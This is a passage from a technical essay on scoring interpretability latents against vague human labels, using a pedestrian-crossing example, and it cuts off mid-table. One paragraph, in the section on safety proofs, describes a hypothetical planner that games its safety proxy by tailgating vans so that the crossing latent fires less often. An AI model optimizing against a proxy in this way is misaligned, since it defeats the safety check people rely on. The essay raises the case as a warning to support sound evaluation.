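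This suggests scoring a latent only on clear cases, since a crisp label on any other scene would be neither right nor wrong. Suppose the admissible boundaries are the strict rule, the majority and the cautious rule, on which the middle latent is 90%, 100% and 90% accurate, respectively. On Williamson's view, at most one of these figures is the real accuracy. Fine would instead count "at least 90% accurate" as true, because it holds on every boundary, and "100% accurate" as neither true nor false.

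Fine's account also allows some tests of borderline cases. Suppose two clips show the same hesitating pedestrian, but in the second she is half a step further into the road. Any admissible boundary that places the first clip under "about to cross" must place the second there too. A latent that fires on the first but not the second is therefore wrong wherever the boundary is, and the auditor can establish this without labeling either clip.

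The standard objection is that supervaluationism makes it true that there is some number of hairs $n$ such that a man with $n$ hairs is bald and a man with $n+1$ isn't, although this isn't true of any particular number. This follows because every admissible way of making "bald" precise sets such a number. Fine replies that the number differs from one way to another, and compares this with an ambiguous sentence. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whether "bank" means a river bank or a money bank, even if "John went to the bank" is true on one reading and false on the other. Fine admits that the result is counterintuitive, but argues that accounts without it can't explain how borderline statements are related.

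For scoring, a bigger problem is that "clear case" is vague too. Fine calls this higher-order vagueness. Someone with slightly less hair than Herbert, for example, may be a borderline case of a borderline case. Hampton's S-shaped curve has no sharp bend where the clear cases stop, so an auditor who scores only clear scenes has to choose a cutoff for "clear". That cutoff is arbitrary too, though it may matter less because fewer people would dispute the label on either side. She should still check whether the score changes when she moves it.

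### What disappears with the borderline scenes

Dropping borderline scenes can remove the scenes that a safety decision depends on. Suppose the full videos show that the pedestrian went on to step into the road in all 200 clear yes scenes, in 30 of the scenes where 70% of people say yes, and in 10 of the scenes where 40% say yes. Suppose also that the car brakes whenever the latent fires.

| Latent | Accuracy on clear scenes | Pedestrians missed, out of 240 | Times the car braked needlessly |
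|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100% | 40 | 0 |
| Middle | 100% | 10 | 70 |
| Wide | 100% | 0 | 160 |

The narrow latent misses one in six of the pedestrians who step out, and an auditor who kept only the clear scenes couldn't distinguish it from the other two. She can partly fix this, without extra labels, by reporting how often each latent fires on the scenes she dropped, which here is 0%, 50% and 100%. From these rates she can tell that the latents would make the car behave differently, but not which one is right.

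### Adding a third answer

Instead of dropping these scenes, the auditor could let annotators answer "borderline". This keeps the scenes in the test and records when an annotator finds a scene borderline, which a forced yes or no hides. But it also gives annotators another way to disagree. Suppose 45% of them now say yes to the first group of borderline scenes, 40% say "borderline" and 15% say no. For the second group, the shares are 20%, 45% and 35%. Everyone still agrees on the clear scenes. A latent that gives the most common answer on every scene matches a randomly chosen annotator (800 + 45 + 45)/1,000 = 89% of the time. The maximum score is therefore 89%, compared with 93% when annotators could only answer yes or no, so the auditor can't compare scores across the two formats.

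Annotators may not use a "borderline" option even if they are given one. Hampton and colleagues' students seldom chose partial membership, even for the most contested items. The option also needs a definition that separates it from "I can't see" and "I don't understand the question".

Fine identifies another difficulty with treating "indefinite" as a third value alongside true and false. Suppose a blob is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite too, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. The values of the parts therefore don't determine the value of the combined statement.

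The same problem arises when a researcher combines labels for several concepts. A pedestrian may be borderline between "about to cross" and "waiting for the car to pass". If the guideline makes these two mutually exclusive, the label for "both" should be no, even though each one alone is borderline. A program can't derive this from the two "borderline" labels alone, so the researcher has to specify how the concepts are related or ask people about the combination.

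### What a safety proof needs

A formal proof of safety leaves less room for undecided cases. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper bound on the chance that it doesn't.

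The specification has to define whether, or to what degree, each modeled outcome is acceptable, and ordinary words don't settle this for every outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues note that "harm" is a vague predicate, with edge cases where people dispute whether someone was harmed.

Their framework allows a set of specifications, so a designer might try to avoid choosing a boundary by proving that the car obeys its rules on every admissible one. For the rule "brake if someone is about to cross", that amounts to using the widest boundary. But suppose she adds "don't brake if nobody is about to cross", which requires the narrowest. When a pedestrian hesitates at the kerb, the car must brake under the widest boundary and must not brake under the narrowest, so no car can obey both rules on every boundary. The designer has to settle on one boundary or decide which rule takes priority. In their own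 driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the second option, using a "rulebook" that puts some rules above others.

If missing a pedestrian is the worse mistake, the designer may stipulate a cautious boundary and count anyone who might be about to cross. Dalrymple and colleagues call this kind of criterion a conservative predicate. Meeting it is sufficient but not necessary for safety. The cautious boundary also causes needless braking, 160 times for the wide latent in the example above.

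Annotators' votes are a poor way to implement such a boundary. Suppose ten people label each scene, and a single yes marks it as containing a possible pedestrian. If each person presses the wrong key on 1% of empty scenes, at least one will do so on $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, of them. About 57 of the 600 empty scenes would then be mislabelled, and a larger panel would mislabel more. A measurable rule, such as "any person within two metres of the road", avoids this problem.

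A latent could enter the proof directly, because Dalrymple and colleagues describe one kind of specification that is written in logic but uses parts of neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states. Suppose the verifier proves that the car slows whenever the latent fires. If the latent fires for 99% of the pedestrians that the cautious rule covers, the car may still fail to slow for the other 1%. The relevant score is therefore recall against the cautious labels, and it carries over to the road only if the test scenes resemble those the car will meet there.

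Optimization can also break the match. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the proxy. A planner that is rewarded for speed but has to slow down whenever the latent fires might learn to drive close behind vans, where fewer pedestrians are in view and the latent fires less often. The latent's score on ordinary clips wouldn't reveal this.

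Sometimes the designer can leave the vague concept out of the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that safety can be easier to define for a whole vehicle than for the parts that detect and classify objects. For example, the requirement that the car never hits anyone can be stated without the concept "about to cross". The system may still rely on the latent to meet that requirement, but the proof no longer depends on what "about to cross" means.

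Later proposals still need definite symbols. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that an agent should learn both a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can operate on. It cites evidence that researchers can measure the error such an abstraction introduces. A small error would support the verifier's proof, but it wouldn't show that people apply the word "crossing" to the same cases as the symbol. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) adds that accurate prediction isn't enough for safety, because errors can also enter through memory, planning, execution or later updates.

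A stipulated boundary changes what the matching score measures. Under the two-metre rule, a latent that responds to anyone near the road gets a perfect score, even if it fires for people waiting for a bus and carries no information about who intends to cross. That may be the right latent for the proof. But if the auditor then reports that the model "detects when a pedestrian is about to cross", she is using the words in their ordinary sense, which she didn't test.

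## Should a latent be scored against the distribution of labels?

An auditor who doesn't want to choose a boundary can keep every annotator's answer. If 70% of people say a pedestrian is about to cross, her target for that scene is 0.7. A latent matches the concept if she can work out from its value what share of a stated population would say yes.

The idea comes mostly from research on language processing. In 2015, Aroyo and Welty questioned whether crowdsourced labels reflect a single truth. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied the distribution of people's judgments and found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, reviewed this work and proposed the term "human label variation", because "disagreement" suggests that the answers can't all be right. Plank treats slips of attention as errors, not variation. She also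 found that most papers on learning from varied labels still tested their systems against a single label for each item.

Since 2021, a series of contests called Learning With Disagreements has encouraged evaluation that takes annotator disagreement into account. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets, including judgments of irony and sarcasm. The 2023 edition combined a distribution score with F1, but the 2025 edition no longer scored predictions against a single label for each item.

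### What each score rewards

Suppose for now that the latent's value $q$ on each scene is already a number between 0 and 1, and that the auditor knows the true share $p$. As before, $h(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no answer.

| Score | Formula for yes-or-no labels | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | average of $-p\log_2 q-(1-p)\log_2(1-q)$ | average of $h(p)$ |
| Manhattan distance | average of $2\lvert p-q\rvert$ | 0 |
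| Soft accuracy | average of $1-\lvert p-q\rvert$ | 1 |
| Soft F1 | $2\sum\min(p,q)\,/\,\sum(p+q)$ | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon score | average of $1-h\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)+\tfrac{h(p)+h(q)}{2}$ | 1 |
| Variance correlation | correlation of $p(1-p)$ with $q(1-q)$ | 1 |

The next table gives these scores for four latents on the 1,000 scenes used earlier (600 with $p = 0$, 100 with $p = 0.4$, 100 with $p = 0.7$ and 200 with $p = 1$). The second latent puts the scenes in the right order but spaces them wrongly, with values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 where $p$ is 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

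| Score | Equal to $p$ | Wrong spacing | Fires only if $p \ge 0.7$ | Equal to $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.185 bits | 0.314 bits | infinite | infinite |
| Manhattan distance | 0 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.72 |
| Soft accuracy | 100% | 92% | 93% | 14% |
| Soft F1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Jensen-Shannon score | 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Variance correlation | 1 | 0.93 | undefined | 1 |

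Cross-entropy is infinite for the third latent because its value is 0 on scenes where 40% of people say yes. Even a perfect latent has a cross-entropy of 0.185 bits, and this minimum changes with the scenes. Cross-entropy can also make a perfect prediction look worse than a poor one. If the latent's value is 0.6, the cross-entropy is 0.97 bits when 60% of people say yes, but only 0.74 bits when everyone does. Subtracting $h(p)$ fixes this and gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect latent. Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024), in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, also found that cross-entropy can give paradoxical results. They judged Manhattan distance more intuitive for yes-or-no labels, and the 2025 contest used it for irony.

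Soft accuracy is the share of the label distribution that the latent predicts correctly. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, introduced it to language processing from remote sensing, where one patch of a satellite image may be part land and part water. They proved that soft accuracy never exceeds the Jensen-Shannon score, which can be close to its maximum even when the prediction is wrong. If 70% of people say yes and the latent's value is 0.4, soft accuracy is 0.70 but the Jensen-Shannon score is 0.93. The two scores can also rank latents differently, as they do for the two middle columns above.

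Harju and Mesaros (2023), in *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall*, compute soft F1 by treating the labels as a fuzzy set, which an item can belong to partly. The overlap between label and prediction on an item is the smaller of the two values. They tested the score on recordings of everyday sounds, for which a contest had turned the shares into crisp labels using a cutoff of 0.5. The contest left six of the 17 kinds of sound out of its evaluation because they had too few segments above the cutoff. A cutoff can also exaggerate small errors. In one of their invented examples, predictions and labels are close together but on opposite sides of 0.5, so ordinary F1 is 0 while soft F1 is 0.84.

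Variance correlation only tests whether the latent is uncertain about the same scenes as people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) use it in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, but point out that a prediction of 0.8 where the share is 0.2 has exactly the right variance. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, a latent that is wrong about every clear scene and still gets a perfect variance correlation. Ni and colleagues therefore also report the average distance between $p$ and $q$.

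### When there are only a few labels

The best values above assume that $p$ is known. In practice the auditor has only the share of yes answers from a few annotators, and even a latent equal to $p$ won't match that share exactly. This mismatch affects some scores more than others.

| Soft accuracy against the observed share | 1 annotator per scene | 3 annotators | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent equal to $p$ | 91.0% | 95.6% | 100% |
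| Latent that fires only if $p \ge 0.7$ | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Best possible latent | 93.0% | 95.9% | 100% |

With one annotator per scene, the latent that discards all information about borderline scenes scores better than the one that matches the label distribution exactly. This is because soft accuracy and Manhattan distance both give the best expected score for predicting the median of the possible label shares, and for a single yes-or-no label that median is always 0 or 1.

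A Manhattan distance of 0 was therefore unachievable in the 2025 contest. Each irony text had about five labels. If, for each text, 30% of readers would call it ironic, a system that predicted 30% every time would still average a distance of about 0.35 from the observed shares. The best team's distance was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for a baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution. Without an estimate of the lowest achievable distance, the 0.42 doesn't show how much systems could still improve.

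Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem. Its formula is linear in the label, so its average over many single labels is the same as its value against $p$, and a latent equal to $p$ gets the lowest expected score. The same is true of the Brier score, the average of $(y-q)^2$ over labels $y$ of 0 or 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\,(y-q)^2 = (p-q)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the latent. On the 1,000 scenes, the expected Brier score is 0.045 for a latent equal to $p$ and 0.070 for one that fires only if $p \ge 0.7$, even with one label per scene. An auditor can therefore compare two latents using single labels on many scenes. She needs several labels per scene to estimate the best possible score or to report Manhattan distance or soft accuracy.

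### Turning an activation into a probability

A latent's raw value is usually not a probability. An activation of 6.2 has no fixed meaning, because doubling a latent and halving its dictionary direction would leave the sparse autoencoder's output unchanged. Even a latent that always lies between 0 and 1, like the one with the wrong spacing above, may not match the share of annotators who answer yes.

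The auditor can convert activations into probabilities by calibrating the latent.

1. She divides the scenes at random into a calibration set and a test set.
2. On the calibration set, she fits a function $g$ that turns the activation $x$ into a predicted share of yes answers. The function must never fall as $x$ rises.
3. She applies $g$ unchanged to the test set and scores $q = g(x)$.

A common choice is the logistic curve, $g(x) = 1/(1+e^{-(a+bx)})$ with $b > 0$. She picks $a$ and $b$ to minimize the cross-entropy. Fitting the curve takes few scenes but assumes an S-shape. Isotonic calibration, which Ushio and colleagues used to estimate ceilings, assumes only that the function never decreases. Suppose five equally large groups of scenes have activations of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and their shares of yes answers are 0.02, 0.30, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.96. The drop from 0.30 to 0.20 violates the assumption,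 so the method replaces both values with their average, 0.25, and keeps the other three unchanged.

The function has to rise because an unrestricted one could make useful predictions even from a latent whose higher activations aren't stronger evidence of crossing. Such a latent might be highest on scenes where opinion is split and lower on both clear noes and clear yeses. The test set has to be separate because isotonic calibration can otherwise fit the quirks of individual labels.

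Calibration can't separate scenes that have the same activation, and most activations in a sparse autoencoder are exactly 0. If a latent is 0 on the 600 clear noes and also on the 100 scenes with $p = 0.4$, calibration gives all 700 a probability of 40/700, or 0.06. That figure also depends on the mix of scenes, and would be 0.004 with 9,000 more clear noes.

A latent can be well calibrated without matching the distribution of labels for each scene. A latent that is always 0.31 predicts the overall share of yes answers correctly but gives every scene the same score. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) consider expected calibration error, a common measure, unsuitable when labels vary because it uses only the probability of the most likely answer. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead.

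A rank-based score such as AUROC needs no calibration, so it suits small test sets, which leave few scenes for fitting a calibration. It is also the better choice if the auditor only claims that a higher activation goes with a stronger case of crossing. She needs calibrated probabilities if she wants to use the latent to forecast how people will answer, for example to send a scene to human reviewers when she predicts that more than 30% of people would disagree with the majority.

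### What does the share of yes answers measure?

A share of 0.7 can be read as the degree to which it is true that the pedestrian is about to cross. According to degree theories of vagueness, "She is about to cross" can be completely true, completely false or anything in between, and it becomes gradually truer as she leans toward the road. Fuzzy logic, a well-known version, gives "A and B" the lower of the degrees of A and B. Fine's objection to a third truth value applies here too, because this rule makes "pink and red" true to degree 0.5 for a blob halfway between the two colors. Soft F1 also takes the lower of two values, but it avoids this problem because it only compares values for the same concept.

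Even if degrees of truth exist, the share of annotators who answer yes doesn't measure them directly. Suppose a label is true of a scene to degree 0.5, and every annotator recognizes this but answers no when in doubt. The share of yes answers is then 0.

Hampton's threshold model explains why the share of people who say yes can differ from how well a scene fits the concept. The model gives this share as $\Phi((s-\theta)/\sigma)$, which depends on the spread of people's judgments, $\sigma$, as well as on the scene. A scene that lies 0.1 above the average threshold gets 84% yes answers if $\sigma$ is 0.1, but only 63% if $\sigma$ is 0.3. The share also changes little near the ends of the scale. For example, nearly everyone says that robins and penguins are both birds, although robins are more typical.

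Hampton argues that similarity to a prototype can explain both how typical an item seems and people's intuitions about how far it belongs to a category. If that is right, a latent could track similarity perfectly and still have poor soft accuracy, because the share of annotators who apply the label is an S-shaped function of similarity. Calibration or a rank-based score would correct for this.

### One scale with three thresholds

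In the threshold model, people can share a scale and disagree only about where the boundary lies. Suppose scenes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 according to how far the pedestrian leans toward the road. Three annotators always say yes above their own thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Two pairs of annotators agree on 80% of scenes and the third pair on 60%, so average agreement is about 73%.

A latent equal to the position on the scale ranks scenes the way each annotator does, so its AUROC against each person's labels is 1, as in the cheekbones example. If the auditor instead pools the labels by giving each scene the answer of one randomly chosen annotator, the AUROC drops to about 0.95, because the pooled score also compares scenes labeled by different annotators. For example, if the lenient annotator accepted a scene at 0.4 and the strict one rejected a scene at 0.6, the pooled score counts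 the latent's ranking of those two scenes as wrong.

No latent could score above 0.95 on the pooled labels, so an auditor who compares this latent's score with that ceiling would correctly find no fault with it. But she wouldn't learn that the missing 0.05 comes entirely from the annotators' different thresholds for what counts as a crossing. All three agree perfectly about which of any two scenes is more of a crossing.

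As in the hidden-context example, accuracy also reaches 100% if the latent has a separate threshold for each annotator.

### Two concepts behind one word

Annotators may also use different concepts, and then no single scale will fit them all. Suppose one annotator judges by how far the pedestrian leans and another by how long the pedestrian looks at the traffic. The two features vary independently, and each annotator says yes to cases in the upper half of their own scale. For comparison, suppose two other annotators both judge by how far the pedestrian leans but have thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75.

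| | One scale, two thresholds | Two concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 25% | 25% |
| Both say no | 25% | 25% |
| Only the first says yes | 50% | 25% |
| Only the second says yes | 0% | 25% |
| Highest AUROC on pooled labels | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Highest average AUROC per annotator | 1 | 0.875 |

The two cases have identical label distributions, with a share of 1 for a quarter of the scenes, 0.5 for half and 0 for a quarter. Cross-entropy, soft F1 and every other score in the first table would therefore have the same best value in both. But an auditor who knows who gave which answer can tell the cases apart. With one scale, the lenient annotator accepts everything that the strict one accepts, whereas with two concepts, each annotator accepts scenes that the other rejects.

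A latent that tracks how far the pedestrian leans would have an AUROC of 1 for the first of the two annotators with different concepts and 0.5, no better than guessing, for the second. A latent that tracks the share of yes answers would have an AUROC of 0.875 for both, even though it matches neither annotator's concept.

Real annotators waver, so their answers are never as tidy as this. Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010), in *A probabilistic threshold model*, tested the threshold theory with the Rasch model, which allows for wavering. They applied it to people's judgments about eight everyday categories. If $s_j$ is the position of item $j$ on the shared scale and $\tau_i$ is the threshold of person $i$, a standard form of the model is

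$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_j-\tau_i)}}$$

The threshold cancels out when one person judges two items. Suppose she accepts exactly one of items $j$ and $k$. The odds that it is $j$ are

$$\frac{e^{s_j-\tau_i}}{e^{s_k-\tau_i}} = e^{s_j-s_k}$$

If $j$ lies one unit above $k$, a person who accepts only one of the two accepts $j$ about 73% of the time, whether that person is strict or lenient. People who use the same scale should therefore favor the same items, apart from chance. If one group consistently favors $j$ and another favors $k$, the single-scale model is wrong.

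*A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, by Verheyen and Storms, extends the model to such cases. It uses "ambiguity" for differences in the criteria people apply and "vagueness" for differences in where they draw the line. For example, people may disagree about whether hiking or darts is the better example of a sport because some look for physical effort and others for rules. People who all look for effort may still disagree about whether hiking is demanding enough to count. The mixture model sorts people into groups, each with its own ordering of the items, and lets thresholds vary within a group. An auditor could use this approach to find out how many concepts her annotators have before she looks for a latent.

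### Scoring each annotator separately

The auditor can score a latent per annotator by computing its AUROC on each person's own labels, then looking at the average and the spread. She needs no thresholds, but each annotator must have labeled a reasonable number of scenes and given both yes and no answers. An annotator with 2 yeses and 18 noes provides only 36 yes-no pairs. The auditor also needs to know who gave each answer, which some datasets, such as CUB, don't record.

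If the latent scores well against each annotator's labels but worse against the pooled labels, the annotators probably share a scale but use different thresholds. If it scores well for some annotators and near 0.5 for others, the latter may have a different concept or may be labeling carelessly. Repeat labels help distinguish these cases, since annotators with a different concept should still agree with their own earlier labels.

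For a score based on yes-or-no answers, such as accuracy, the auditor can instead set a different threshold on the latent for each annotator. She has to fit these thresholds on scenes she doesn't use for scoring. Otherwise the extra thresholds will raise the score even for a latent that carries no information.

The 2025 contest had a similar task, in which systems predicted how each annotator would answer. The three best teams also derived their predicted distributions from these individual predictions. One of the three, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), prompted language models with examples of each annotator's earlier answers.

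Predicting individuals' labels was much easier for some datasets than for others. In one dataset, the same four people judged 500 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other. The best error rate there was 0.12, compared with 0.35 for always giving the most frequent answer. For the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, the best error rate was 0.29 and the baseline's was 0.32. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the number of annotators explains this difference. But the four annotators had also written explanations of their answers, and the best systems for that dataset used those explanations. All the annotators in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well any system would predict the labels of a new annotator.

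### Who answers, how carefully, and how often

One objection to scoring against the label distribution is that the distribution depends on who the annotators are. Suppose 80% of drivers and 50% of pedestrians label a scene "yes". The share of "yes" labels is 0.68 if 60% of the annotators are drivers and 0.56 if 20% are. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that community insiders label gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and that judgments of what is toxic vary with annotators' political and racial attitudes. For less socially charged questions, such as how similar two words are, demographic traits don't consistently explain the differences between annotators.

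A majority label also depends on the population, but the dependence is harder to see. The label may flip when the population changes, and it doesn't show whether opinion was close. The objection is a reason to name the population and choose one that fits the use. For a driving model, that might be people who drive or walk in the city where the car will operate.

The label distribution also mixes error with vagueness. If annotators press the wrong key on 5% of scenes, a clear yes gets only 95% yes labels and looks slightly vague. A latent gets credit for predicting 0.95, although nobody thinks the case is doubtful. Plank accepts that researchers need to separate errors from real variation and says they have largely overlooked the problem.

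A second round of judgments, like the one Chew and colleagues analyzed, can help identify slips. But like the deconvolution described earlier, it may also remove real hesitation about borderline cases.

The last objection is that collecting enough labels is expensive. For an evenly split scene, the share has a standard error of 0.22 with five labels and still 0.07 with 50. Asking one person for a probability isn't a reliable shortcut, as the CUB-S participants showed. Cross-entropy and the Brier score reduce the cost because they can compare latents with one label per scene. The auditor could then estimate the best possible score by collecting many labels for a small random sample of scenes.

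The auditor also has to decide which answers to allow. Pavlovic and colleagues let people answer "unsure" for each digit that a handwritten image might show. They calculated the distribution twice, once counting "unsure" as a full yes and once as half a yes. Neither weight is more correct, so an auditor with such labels should check whether her ranking of latents changes with the weight.

### Do models track human disagreement?

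Scoring a latent against the label distribution makes most sense if models represent something like that distribution. Recent studies have looked mainly at models' outputs rather than single latents, and they find a weak to moderate relationship between those outputs and the label distribution.

Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, compared human disagreement about sentence pairs with several measures of model uncertainty, such as how much models disagreed with one another. The measures that didn't use the correct answer had rank correlations with human disagreement of 0.18 to 0.39 on one collection and −0.02 to 0.18 on another. Measures that used the correct answer, such as how many models got a pair wrong, reached 0.44 on the first and 0.25 on the second. How hard a text is for models is therefore only weakly related to how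 much people disagree about it.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to predict how much people's ratings of offensive, hateful or toxic comments would vary. The correlations between predicted and observed variance ranged from 0.29 to 0.45. These figures understate how well the models did, because the comments in two of the three datasets had only about four or five ratings each. A variance calculated from so few ratings is unreliable, so even a model that predicted the true variance perfectly would have a correlation well below 1.

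The same study separates comments that many people find doubtful from those on which people take opposite sides. If $P_{\text{low}}$, $P_{\text{mid}}$ and $P_{\text{high}}$ are the shares of low, middle and high ratings, its opposition index is

$$2\cdot\min(P_{\text{low}},\,P_{\text{high}})\cdot(1-P_{\text{mid}})$$

The index is 0 if everyone answers "maybe" and 1 if half the people say "not offensive" and the other half "offensive". A forced yes-or-no question could produce a 50–50 split in both cases. Models were less accurate on comments with a high index and often underestimated how opposed the answers were.

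Training can make a model worse at matching the distribution of labels. Ni and colleagues asked language models what share of annotators would say yes. They compared models trained to reason with rewards for verifiably correct answers against ordinary versions built on the same base models. On texts that had split the annotators, the reasoning models came closer to the human share in 18% of comparisons. On randomly chosen texts, most of which were less contested, they came closer in 62%. The ordinary models usually did better when they wrote out their reasoning first, so the cause is more likely to be training on questions with a single correct answer than reasoning itself. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

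In more than nine out of ten comparisons, asking a model directly for the share of people who would say yes predicted the human distribution better than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers. Repeated sampling measures how much the model's answers vary, which may be unrelated to how much people disagree.

Pavlovic and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training on human label distributions helps. They recruited 480 people to label images of digits, with about six people per image, and trained small networks on different versions of the labels. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on label distributions were more accurate, but part of the gain may have come from correcting wrong labels. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore also trained networks on the new majority labels alone. Label distributions still improved accuracy somewhat, but they improved calibration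 on difficult images more. They also made the networks' predictions more uncertain for images that people were unsure about.

Some of the images were artificial blends of two digits, with label distributions calculated by another model. For about a third of these blends, the most common human answer differed from the model's. Networks learned the model's distributions easily, but their uncertainty didn't match people's. An auditor therefore can't replace human answers with a model's estimate of what is borderline. A latent may also match the label distribution poorly because of the labels used to train its model, since crisp labels carry little information about where people split 70–30.

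## Should a latent be scored against an idealized version of the concept?

Scoring a latent against people's answers, whether single labels or distributions, rewards it for reproducing their mistakes. An auditor may instead want to know whether the latent gets the concept right, and would then compare it with an idealized concept. The phrase "idealized concept" can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | What decides the label | What it assumes |
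|---|---|---|
| Hidden true label | A fact about the scene, which annotators report with some error | Every scene has one correct answer |
| Informed judgment | What annotators would say with full information and after discussion | They would come to agree |
| Expert verdict | What a panel of specialists settles on | The specialists' concept is the one the auditor wants |
| Revised concept | A definition written to serve a stated purpose better than the ordinary word does | People accept the purpose and the definition |

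Suppose a pedestrian hesitates at the kerb while a van hides her feet. If a second camera shows that she has already stepped down, informed annotators and experts will probably agree that the concept applies. If it shows that she is still wavering, informed annotators may stay split, a panel of traffic engineers may decide that the concept doesn't apply, and a designer who wants cars to slow down early may define it to include her. Whether there is also a hidden true label depends on which theory of vagueness is correct.

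### From a loose idea to a definition

Political scientists have a similar problem when they measure democracy. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) distinguish the background concept, which is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word, from the systematized concept, which is the specific version a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The researcher then chooses a scoring procedure and applies it to cases.

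Suppose an index gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the ruling party lost the presidency and handed over power. A critic might object that the scoring procedure misapplies the index's definition of democracy, or that the definition itself is poor. Adcock and Collier treat only the first objection as a question of valid measurement. A researcher who instead tests the measure against the background concept, which has several competing meanings, may get a different answer for each meaning.

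"About to cross" is a background concept too. An auditor could systematize it as "will step into the road within two seconds if no vehicle is coming". If a latent then scores badly, she can ask separately whether the latent fails to track this definition and whether the definition is a good one.

She may also need to revise the definition when she meets cases she hadn't foreseen. Adcock and Collier describe such a revision to the definition of democracy. Some civilian governments in Central and South America came to power in fairly free elections but had little authority over matters the military kept for itself. Definitions based on electoral procedure counted these countries as democracies, so scholars added the requirement that an elected government must have real power to rule. The new definition captured the original idea better. The auditor could likewise add that a pedestrian who stumbles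 into the road wasn't "about to cross". But if she makes such changes after seeing which scenes the latent gets wrong, she may end up fitting the concept to the latent.

### Estimating a hidden true label

The standard method for estimating hidden labels comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, set out to estimate how often individual observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the true answer. Their model assumes that each item has a true class, that each annotator has one fixed error rate for true yeses and another for true noes, and that annotators make their errors independently given the true class.

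Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label 100 clips. The table shows their labels for 50 of them, and the labels for the other 50 are the same with every yes and no swapped.

| Ana | Ben | Carla | Clips | Majority | Final probability of a true yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 25 | yes | 99% |
| yes | yes | no | 10 | yes | 95% |
| yes | no | yes | 10 | yes | 95% |
| no | yes | yes | 5 | yes | 28% |

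The probabilities come from a loop, which software such as Toloka's *DawidSkene* runs automatically.

1. Start by treating the majority answer as the truth.
2. Work out how accurate each annotator would then be. Ana matches the majority on 90% of clips, and Ben and Carla each match it on 80%.
3. Use these rates to work out how likely each clip is to be a true yes. In the bottom row, the three answers have a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 if the truth is yes and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 if it is no. Yes and no are equally common overall, so the probability of a true yes is 0.064/0.100, or 64%.
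4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the majority answers, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

For the clips in the bottom row, the probability that the true label is yes falls from 64% to 55% on the second pass, drops below 50% on the fourth and ends at 28%. The method's final labels for these clips therefore match Ana's rather than the majority's. Its final accuracy estimates are 95% for Ana and 72% for each of the others.

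The reason is that Ana agrees with each of the others on 70% of clips, while they agree with each other on only 60%. If annotators $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$ and err independently, their agreement $A_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2A_{ij}-1 = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

Combining the three agreement rates gives $(2a_{\text{Ana}}-1)^2 = 0.4 \times 0.4/0.2 = 0.8$, so Ana's accuracy is 0.947. This calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it depends entirely on the errors being independent.

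### When the model finds a truth that isn't there

Suppose Ben and Carla learned the job from the same person and always give the same answer, while Ana agrees with them on 70% of clips. The formula implies that Ben and Carla are never wrong and Ana is right 70% of the time. But the labels would be the same if Ana were always right and Ben and Carla shared a rule that fails on 30% of clips. The model treats Ben's and Carla's answers as independent reports, although Carla's add no information to Ben's.

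A vague concept causes a different problem. Return to the three annotators who share a scale from 0 to 1 but have thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. By construction, none of these thresholds is the correct one. Dawid and Skene's model still fits their labels perfectly, with these results:

| Annotator's threshold | Says yes to "true" yeses | Says no to "true" noes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 60% |
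| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
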